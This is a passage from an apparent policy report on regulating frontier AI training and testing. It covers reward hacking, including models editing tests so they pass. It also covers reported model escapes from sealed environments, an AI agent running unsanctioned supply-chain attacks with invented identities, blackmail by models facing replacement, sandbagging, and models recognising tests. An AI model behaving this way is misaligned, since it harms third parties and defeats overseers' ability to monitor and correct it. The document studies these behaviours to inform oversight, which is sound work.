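Pre-training corrects the model at every word, moving it towards what people wrote. In reinforcement learning on a long task, the model may open files, run programs and search for information over hundreds of steps before anything scores the result. A high score makes every step in the sequence more likely, including steps the developer would have objected to, so the model can learn methods that appear nowhere in its training data.

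Suppose a developer trains a model to repair faulty programs, giving it one point if the program passes a set of tests and zero if it fails. Genuine attempts at a repair pass 30% of the time. The model can also cheat by editing the tests so that any program passes. This always works, but at first the model does it in only 1% of attempts. Suppose, for simplicity, that each round of training scales each approach's share of attempts in proportion to its average score. The odds of cheating then grow by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, each round. Cheating rises from 1% of attempts to 3%, 10%, 27%, 55% and, after five rounds, 81%.

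OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding ways to receive high rewards in training without achieving the intended outcome.

Catching some of the cheating may not be enough to stop it. If the developer detects a share *d* of the cheating and scores it zero, cheating earns 1 − *d* on average, which is more than the 0.3 a genuine repair earns unless *d* is above 70%. Deducting a point for each detected case lowers the average to 1 − 2*d*, so detecting 35% is enough. But genuine work earns nothing on tasks that are impossible because whoever wrote them made a mistake. On those tasks, the developer has to catch half of the cheating with the deduction, and all of it without. A legal duty to "monitor for cheating" would therefore achieve little unless it also covered broken tasks and how detected cheating is scored.

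### How far cheating spreads

Reward hacking would be a minor problem if models did it only in the tasks where they learned it. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it spreads to other tasks in August 2026, in a study described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. They deliberately trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus on the worst environments they could find. An environment is the simulated setting, with its tools and scoring, in which a model practises. Many of the ones they chose were malformed or impossible tasks of the kind just described.

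The researchers called the resulting model Hacker Opus and collected dozens of examples of it cheating and hacking. It also did so in a simulation of the conditions in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Yet it did no worse than ordinary Opus on safety tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, or to escape onto the internet when urged to. The researchers could get it to do such things only by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

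Cheating on graded tasks spread only to other graded tasks, whereas the effect of training on insecure code spread to unrelated conversations. This is reassuring for someone asking a chatbot about history, but less so for a business that gives an agent a target and checks only whether it was met, since such work may look much like a graded task. The finding comes from one company's model, Claude, and its earlier safety training may have helped to contain the damage, so another developer's model could turn out worse.

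Hacker Opus would have passed a safety test made up of ordinary harmful requests. An evaluator who knew about the training environments would have known to add a visible grader to the test. Information about training techniques is therefore useful to a regulator even if no rule restricts them.

### Banning a technique

The law could ban a technique, or it could require a company to get permission before using it, to notify a regulator, or to publish its practice and keep to it.

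The best-known proposal for a ban comes from Cohen and colleagues, who argued in *Science* in 2024 that nobody should develop sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, describes these as agents that could plan over long periods far more effectively than people. Seizing control of its surroundings is often the best strategy for such an agent, whatever its goal, so it may deceive people or resist being switched off. Testing can't rule this out, because a real-world test might cause the disaster it was meant to detect, and an agent may recognise an artificial test and behave well until release. Cohen and colleagues conclude that regulators should prohibit any long-term planning agent trained with enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities, even without proof that it has them.

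If the argument is right, a ban that comes too late could allow irreparable harm, while an early one would only block some useful products. But it is hard to say where the ban should begin. Osogami notes that Cohen and colleagues don't specify how many resources are too many, and that training compute is the only specific criterion they suggest. A training threshold would also miss the planning ability that an agent gains at inference. Regulators would also have to define "long-term" with a number. A low limit would prohibit products now on sale, because companies already train agents on tasks that take many steps, while a high limit would depend on an ability that nobody can measure before training.

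Osogami would regulate how long an agent may act on its own, regardless of how its developer trained it. If experience shows that sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, the agent may take *T* actions before a person has to step in. This avoids having to define a training method but requires defining an action, which Osogami says can be anything from uttering a word to moving a robotic arm. An operator could also get around the limit by chaining short runs together, each starting from notes left by the last. The limit applies in practice only to operators who obey it, so it gives no protection against a thief who has copied the model.

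OpenAI has accepted something like a conditional ban on one technique. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (The Star, 2026) reports that the company told Congress in September that nobody was yet doing fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI would drive the development of its own successors, and that OpenAI shouldn't pursue it until it could do so safely. The effect of such a ban would depend on how "fully" was defined, because a company could have one employee approve the system's decisions and say that the process was no longer fully autonomous.

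### The training pauses of 2026

A prior-permission rule lets a company use a technique once the company has shown that it can do so safely. OpenAI came close to imposing this on itself in 2026, when it twice stopped training and set conditions for starting again.

In its statement of 18 August, OpenAI attributed the first pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its published policy on severe risks, already required safeguards during development for any model at that level, whether or not the company meant to release it. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

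The new conditions required stronger isolation for any workload that ran code written by a model. They also required monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools if the model was at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring would use roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent might therefore continue for up to an hour after detection, which is a long time if it is attacking a network.

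These measures didn't prevent another escape on 20 September, when a model got out of its sealed environment by exploiting a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI paused frontier training again and restarted it on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

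Anthropic, by contrast, delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. A model in pre-training only predicts text and has no tools to break into anything. Delaying that stage gives safety researchers more time before the next jump in ability, but it doesn't fix a flawed score or an insecure test environment.

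The pauses show that a large developer can stop a particular kind of training for a few weeks and stay in business. They are weaker evidence that voluntary restraint will last. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, but it decides for itself when its safeguards are insufficient. It also says its pause hurt its competitive position and that it didn't know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. Outsiders would find it hard to check either company's account.

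### Safety cases as permission to train

On 28 September, while its second pause was still in force, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to AI development, which includes training and fine-tuning.

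A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release, because training will change the model that the case describes. The word "continuing" in OpenAI's proposal allows a partial solution, in which a developer stops at a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), tests it, and argues only that the next stage is safe.

The argument's main claim might be that the next stage won't cause serious harm outside the laboratory, because the scoring doesn't reward cheating, a model that misbehaves can't get out, and staff will notice and stop it if it tries. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the evidence OpenAI would want for each supporting claim. For the scoring, developers should use agents and people to clean up the training tasks, and should penalise attempts to exploit them. They should also track whether the model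 recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which training must stop. For containment, they should repeatedly attack their own systems using checkpoints from the run. For monitoring, they should keep tamper-proof records of what agents did and have a system that pauses a run automatically, which would remove the hour's delay in the August procedure.

Containment is currently the main safeguard. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment (training a model to behave as intended) to prevent harm, so during research it depends heavily on restricting what models can reach. Its evidence is mixed. Teams of agents powered by its best hacking models looked for ways out and found previously unknown software flaws, escapes from virtual machines, and hidden channels through which agents could communicate. But they found no route to the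 internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors, according to the statement in ETV Bharat. This doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that monitors would detect. The model in training may also become a better hacker than the models that tested its containment, and a model that underperformed on purpose in those tests would make the containment look stronger than it was.

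Someone also has to judge the safety case. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, so the company is giving itself permission to proceed. If the law required safety cases, a regulator or an independent assessor would need to understand the argument well enough to reject it, and to do so within days, because an idle training cluster is very expensive. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

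The law would also have to specify which runs need a case. Around the end of November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of ability. They favoured basing the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity suits this purpose badly. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning produces most of those improvements. Two models could have the same perplexity even if only one had learned to hack, so the levels would have to depend mainly on the other evaluations.

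### Notification and published practice

A duty to notify is much lighter, because the company only has to tell the regulator that it is using a technique and can then carry on. Caputo recommends something close to this, which is that regulators monitor algorithmic innovation alongside data and inference compute. The main benefit is that officials would learn about a new method while only a few companies were using it, and could tell evaluators what to look for.

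The regulator should ask what a model can do during training, what scores its actions, and how the developer uses the scores. A form that asked about methods by name, such as "reinforcement learning", would soon be useless because companies constantly rename and combine them. The regulator also has to decide how often to ask. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) describes posts in which an anonymous OpenAI security engineer said that thousands of researchers build, modify and test training environments. A notice for each environment would overwhelm the regulator, but one for each large training run, with an update when the tools or the type of scoring change, seems manageable.

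The lightest form of regulation requires a company to publish how it trains its models and to do what it has published. OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. Such documents can be more detailed than any statute, and the company can change them within days of an incident, but it can also weaken them just as quickly. A law can reduce that risk by penalising false statements and requiring the company to justify each change.

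A shared standard would be harder for one company to weaken. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Companies that write their own standard may require only what they already do, so a legislature shouldn't adopt it without an outside review.

### A rule on live internet access

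OpenAI's response to the September escape shows what a narrow technique rule might require. It now trains frontier models without the live internet. Agents practise instead in an "offline world" of saved web pages, with browsers and other tools that work only inside it. A legislator might turn this into a single sentence:

> During reinforcement learning on a frontier model, the developer must not give the model access to the live internet.

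This sounds strict but would probably have missed both of the incidents that prompted it. The Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation, not training. In September, OpenAI hadn't given the model access. The model took it by exploiting a mistake. A second draft fixes both problems:

> The developer of an unreleased frontier model must prevent it from exchanging data with any computer outside a sealed environment while people or software score its actions. The regulator may approve exceptions. The developer must report any breach within three days.

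The second draft doesn't mention reinforcement learning, and this omission also makes relabelling harder. The table compares how the two drafts would apply to some things a company might do.

| What the company does | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the model act online, keeps the successful attempts and trains on them as ordinary text | Arguably outside | Covered, because someone must score the attempts to select them |
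| Calls the run an evaluation, then keeps whichever version scored best | Outside | Covered |
| Lets an old, released model act online and trains the new one on its records | Outside | Outside |
| Lets employees use the model online and later trains on the sessions they rated | Outside | Covered, along with much ordinary internal use |
| Trains the model on a saved copy of the web | Allowed | Allowed |

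The second draft still leaves the old-model route open, though that route is less dangerous if the old model has already passed its safety tests. The draft also covers too much internal use, since employees rate the tools they work with. An exception for internal use that has passed a safety review would help, but it would give companies a motive to call more of their training "internal use". And if "frontier model" means one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as in California, neither draft covers a small distilled model that is good at hacking.

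The rules should also define a sealed environment. After the July breach, OpenAI closed some connections but kept others for metrics, logging and authentication. Its test agents then found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The regulator should therefore approve each remaining connection by name, because a general exemption for "essential services" would allow the same vulnerabilities.

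#### What an inspector would need to see

An inspector would begin with a list of every run on the cluster and the chip-hours each one used. If the chip-hours don't add up to the cluster's total, the company has left something out. For a sample of runs, the inspector would read the code that scores the model and trace whether the company used the scores to change any parameters or choose which version to keep. This would expose training that the company had labelled as something else.

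To check the seal, the inspector would need the network settings, the list of services the model can reach, and records of outgoing traffic. The traffic records should come from the cloud provider or network operator where possible. OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, but this doesn't show that the company recorded everything. The inspector should also be able to bring in an independent team to attempt an escape.

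If the rule were failing, website owners would trace attacks to the network of a laboratory that had never reported them. Strict penalties could make this worse by giving companies a reason to hide escapes, but lower fines for companies that report promptly would help.

#### Whether the cost is worth it

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. InfoCom reports that he also doubted the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. OpenAI has since shown that a company can block its models' access without moving its staff. It says the live internet isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Adler's second point favours a legal rule, since the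 burden would then fall on every competitor and put none of them behind. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* notes that Anthropic has also begun restricting access for its newest models, so the extra burden of a legal duty may now be small for both companies.

The cost would be harder to bear for a smaller laboratory, which would have to build or buy its own copy of the web. A regulator could reduce the cost by letting several companies share a copy.

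### Secrecy and changing methods

Every rule on training techniques except a ban requires companies to describe methods they regard as trade secrets. Confidential filing addresses their commercial concerns but increases the risk of theft, because the regulator would hold every leading company's methods in one place. Inspectors should therefore read scoring code and network settings at the company's premises wherever they can, and take away only their conclusions.

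Rules about training techniques also go out of date faster than most. Caputo warns that overly specific rules can become a trap as technology changes, and laws about reinforcement learning could become obsolete as quickly as those based on pre-training. Some agents may soon learn continuously while they work, which Osogami points out would blur the distinction between training and inference. The second draft above would last longer than the first because it names an activity and a danger instead of a method, but it too assumes a clear moment of release.

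A badly chosen rule could prohibit safer techniques. After the escapes of 2026, a legislature might reasonably have required developers to read each model's written reasoning during training and penalise any sign of deception. But such penalties can make the reasoning less informative, because the model may learn to omit the incriminating part and still misbehave. A hasty law of this kind would have banned the better practice, recommended in OpenAI's guidelines, of keeping the reasoning out of automated grading so that monitors can still learn from it.

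A broad ban on reinforcement learning would do similar damage, since OpenAI also uses it to train models to be more honest about their actions and to discourage unsafe behaviour. Heavy penalties in a technique rule should therefore apply only to containment, because an inspector can check the result and few safer methods require breaching it. Until researchers know more, how to score a model's behaviour is better left to published practice and notification. Even the containment rule should expire after a year or two unless the regulator renews it. OpenAI says it will keep its models offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company didn't say what those safeguards would be.

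## Testing model behaviour with automated evaluations

Rules on data, compute and training methods target the causes of a model's behaviour. A regulator can also require tests of the behaviour itself, as the EU's AI Act does for models above the compute threshold. Software runs and scores automated evaluations, so testers can repeat them hundreds or thousands of times, which is rarely practical with human participants.

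### How testers run an evaluation

To tell a regulator how often an agent goes outside its permitted scope, testers first define that behaviour. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as an action that is out of scope or against the rules and that the model takes as a shortcut to its goal. METR (2026) defines it slightly differently, as improving a result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy the task disallows. This difference makes it unsafe to compare the two organisations' rates directly.

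Next, the testers build tasks in which the behaviour could occur. In AISI's hacking tasks, the model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system, and the rules state what it may attack. The environment also contains targets outside those limits, because otherwise no model could break the rules and every model would get a perfect score.

The testers then connect the model to its tools through a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. They set a limit on time or tokens, and decide whether to leave the developer's safeguards switched on. METR believes that even the wording of the instructions, or the prompts in the scaffold, can change how often a model cheats.

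A model may act differently each time it attempts the same task, so testers run many trials. A program can score some results exactly, such as whether the model found the right flag. But no one can list every way of breaking the rules in advance, so AISI has another language model read the record of each run and mark any cheating.

Finally, the testers compare the result with a limit fixed beforehand. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of twelve companies' policies. Under the EU's code of practice, companies are meant to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Most companies describe their thresholds in words. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for example, covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Two honest testers could disagree about whether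 a score of 60% on a biology test meets that description, so someone has to turn the description into a number before the results arrive. Rules on release and use should then settle what the law does with a model that exceeds the limit.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's capabilities are what it can do under favourable conditions, and its propensities are what it tends to do under ordinary ones. To test for a capability, testers switch off safeguards, provide good tools and allow a large budget. The result is a minimum, because a better scaffold might have produced a higher score. To test for a propensity, they give the model the kind of instructions it would get in use, without encouraging or discouraging the behaviour.

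Whether a regulator needs to test a model's capability or its propensity depends on the harm. Someone who wants a biological weapon already intends harm and will try hard to get help, so the model's capability matters most. When an agent leaves its permitted scope, nobody asked for the harm, so propensity matters too. METR concentrated on capabilities when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because it thought that, with current models, they limit the risk of a catastrophic loss of control more than propensities do. It expects propensities to become more important as models improve.

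Propensity tests are harder to design fairly. In one Anthropic study, models that faced replacement sometimes resorted to blackmail, and critics asked whether the scenario had steered them into it. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Lynch, who worked on the study, as saying that the researchers closed off other options until the harmful one was optimal. He maintained that the model could still have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger said the researchers had always presented the result as a stress test, not as normal use. Both defences seem fair, but they mean that a regulator can't use the blackmail rate to predict what customers will experience. Such a test shows that a behaviour is possible, but testers need scenarios that resemble real use to estimate how common it is.

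### How many trials are enough

The sampling arithmetic for training data also works for trials. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, so 3,000 trials without a failure give a bound of about 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out one failure in every thousand uses, which would mean about 1,000 failures a day if people use the model a million times a day.

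The table extends the calculation. Its last column assumes $168 per trial, the median cost of a run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in a long hacking test, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Possible failures a day at a million uses | Cost at $168 a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | $16,800 |
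| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $504,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | $5 million |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 | $504 million |

Testing a model on a short question costs far less than testing it on a long task, so testers can ask a great many short questions. They can't realistically run enough long tasks to rule out rare failures through testing alone.

Many tests also contain fewer independent trials than they appear to. If testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the 3,000 runs amount to only 30 independent trials. With no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is then about 9.5% instead of 0.1%. A regulator should ask how many different scenarios a test contained as well as how many runs.

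When a model fails some trials, regulators have to decide whether the limit applies to the observed failure rate or to the upper bound of its confidence interval. Suppose the limit is 1% and the testers run 3,000 trials. The model can fail up to 29 times if the observed rate must be below 1%, but only 20 times if the 95% upper bound must be. The stricter version makes developers bear the uncertainty. This gives them a reason to pay for more trials, because a larger test narrows the gap between the observed rate and the upper bound.

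In tests for dangerous capabilities, a single genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but failures prove much less. A model that failed 12 times out of 12 might still succeed in up to 22% of attempts.

All these figures are valid only if test conditions match use. A bound calculated from polite questions in English does not cover users who write in another language or who try to make the model fail. Users who want it to fail can also keep trying. A failure with a 0.1% chance in one attempt has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 attempts.

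### What recent tests found

#### Breaking into a simulated network

AISI has published its most detailed results on hacking. Its early tests were short puzzles, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in a sequence of steps. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps.

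In April 2026, AISI ran its ranges with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did much better than earlier models, and its results were still improving when it reached the limit, so AISI expected a larger budget to improve them further. It couldn't finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI tested next, became the second model to complete one of the multi-step attacks.

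These ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network. AISI acknowledged that they had no active defenders or defensive software, and that models were not penalised for setting off alarms. They also contained weaknesses planted by the designers. AISI addressed some of these gaps with a harder range called Zero Energy, a fictional company's network with endpoint protection, encrypted or signed internal traffic and no planted route in. AISI published the results on 1 December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Starting without any login details, the models had to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research division's administrator.

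*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

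Those conditions still differed from real use. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and a Windows security feature was disabled because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. That seems right, because the test is strong evidence of a capability but much weaker evidence of how a real attack would turn out.

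#### Leaving the permitted scope

AISI has also measured how often models break the rules of its hacking tasks. All five models in its July 2026 study sometimes tried to cheat. The rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less. AISI concluded that training techniques have a large effect on cheating, which supports requiring developers to disclose how they score models during training.

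A more worrying result came in September. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would attack targets outside a cyber evaluation, as other models had done in real incidents. AISI told it only to complete the evaluation. Language models simulated the entire setting, including the internet, so the attacks couldn't harm anyone. AISI had again switched off the classifiers that would normally block hacking.

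GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say only listed, local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally attacked outside targets.

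A regulator would want to know the number of runs behind each percentage. Both 29.2% and 6.3% would fit 48 runs per model (14 and 3 attacks), but also some larger numbers. If GPT-5.5 had no attacks in 48 runs, its true attack rate could still plausibly be as high as about 6%, so the test couldn't show that it was safer than Sol.

OpenAI reported seemingly opposite results from its own tests, in which Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. The two findings could both be true, because Astra may behave better than Sol in everyday programming and worse in a hacking exercise. A limit such as "no more than 1% out-of-scope actions" is therefore unclear unless the rule also specifies the kind of task.

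#### One model with three scores

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR gives models more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. From the results it estimates a "50% time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's estimate was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

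Sol cheated more than any other public model that METR had tested on the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the alternatives:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
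| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest of the three estimates is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. METR didn't consider any of them robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in capabilities.

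Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for testing whether a model can do the work as intended. But it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. If a law set a limit of 24 hours, Sol would pass under METR's usual rule and fail under either alternative, so the law would have to specify how to count cheating before anyone ran the test.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's report. METR said this review didn't change its conclusions, but warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. The EU's code of practice gives outside evaluators a stronger position. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), companies that sign it should normally engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model and give them adequate access and resources. The code recommends giving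 evaluators at least 20 business days with the model before release.

### How tests mislead

#### Faulty tasks

A test may include impossible tasks or mark correct answers as wrong. In 2024 OpenAI had experienced programmers check 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark. The programmers flagged 61% of them because the automatic checks might reject a valid solution. OpenAI helped publish a cleaned set of 500 problems, but a later audit found faults in that set too. Evaluators can usually spot a faulty task because every strong model fails it or because an answer marked wrong looks right to an expert.

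Faults in an evaluation can affect safety as well as accuracy. AISI once misconfigured a hacking task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for another way and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. In Zero Energy, by contrast, a mistake in a router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer network, so they skipped a stage that AISI had meant to test. AISI plans to test future models from both starting points.

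Testers can catch many faults in a test by having an expert complete each task first and by reading the records of runs that succeed or fail unexpectedly. A regulator should require testers to publish corrections and rescore earlier models, since otherwise a model may appear to improve when only the test has changed.

#### Saturation and leaked answers

A test can no longer distinguish between models once most of them score close to 100%. This happened to AISI's shorter hacking tasks in spring 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored nearly full marks. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a test it predicted no model released in 2026 would solve. But Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke in on its first attempt.

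Rapid progress makes this hard to avoid. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would slightly more than double while testers spent five months building a range. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since outpaced the estimate.

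A perfect score can also mean that the model saw the answers during training. After Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI worried that this had happened and built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did far better than Sol on the new test, so leaked answers can't explain its whole advantage.

Testers can delay saturation by including tasks well beyond current models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a hacking test with four levels of difficulty, in which Astra failed most of the medium and hard tasks and all of those at the top level. Lawmakers should specify the ability they are worried about and let the regulator replace the test, because a law that named one benchmark could be useless within a year.

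#### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting the model to show what it can do, and testers who do it badly will underestimate the danger. A token limit that is too low is a common cause. AISI's February estimate allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. The tests differ, but a tester who applied AISI's limit to Zero Energy would probably have recorded 12 failures and called the network secure.

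If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, the test hasn't reached the model's limit. Testers should increase the budget or at least publish the scores at several budgets, so readers can see the trend. Companies whose duties depend on the score have little reason to elicit the model's full capabilities, and METR found commitments to do so in only seven of the twelve company policies it compared. Outside testers can elicit more if the company gives them a version of the model with few safeguards. The EU's code says adequate access may include such a version.

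The model itself may also deliberately underperform on tests, which is known as sandbagging. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting it in an exercise where auditors examined deliberately altered models. An unexplained gap between a low test score and good performance in everyday use would be a warning sign.

#### Unreliable graders

Using one model to grade another introduces the grader's errors. A grader may give higher scores to longer answers, for example, or to answers written in a style like its own. AISI revised its cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by checking it against examples that people had found by hand. Because the monitor still misses some cases, AISI treats its published cheating rates as minimums.

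A grader's small errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a grader catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of innocent runs. If the model breaks the rules in 12% of runs, the grader flags 11.4%, which is close to the truth. If the model breaks them in 0.1% of runs, the grader flags about 2.1%, and only one flag in 26 is real. People therefore have to check the flagged runs. Missed violations also weaken a clean result. If the grader misses half of all violations, finding none in 3,000 trials puts the upper bound on the violation rate at 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

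Testers can't reliably detect cheating by asking the model about it. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and less than half the time they described what they had done as wrong. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Testers should score outcomes with an ordinary program wherever they can, and have people grade a random sample of the rest.

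#### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed models records from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Recent models may well be better at this. METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its September results. In another experiment, AISI placed an agent in a sealed environment with some identifying details hidden, and reported that the agent still worked out the institute's name and inferred who one of its operators was.

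A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in real use. It might behave well because it expects someone to be watching, or attack a network because it believes the network is fake. Testers can look for remarks about testing in the model's reasoning and compare runs with and without them, though OpenAI accepts that auditors will also need techniques that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. Testers can also make the test more realistic, for example by replaying genuine tasks, as OpenAI did with its internal coding work.

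Making an evaluation more realistic can also make it more dangerous. When AISI compared two ranges across 122 runs and seven models, it gave the models live internet access, partly to match the conditions of a human attacker. Some agents then took action against real people and organisations. OpenAI says AISI hadn't told the agents explicitly how they could and couldn't use the internet, which may have contributed. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which is safer but gives a model one more clue that it is in a test.

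METR found Sol's faults partly reassuring, because they were obvious and OpenAI had reported them. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since training could have taught the model to hide them. METR says a conventional test before release can't settle whether a model is hiding faults, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A regulator can also compare test results with incidents in monitored use. If a model misbehaves much more often in use than it did under test, either it recognised the test or the test left out conditions that affect its behaviour.

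## Testing model behaviour with human evaluators

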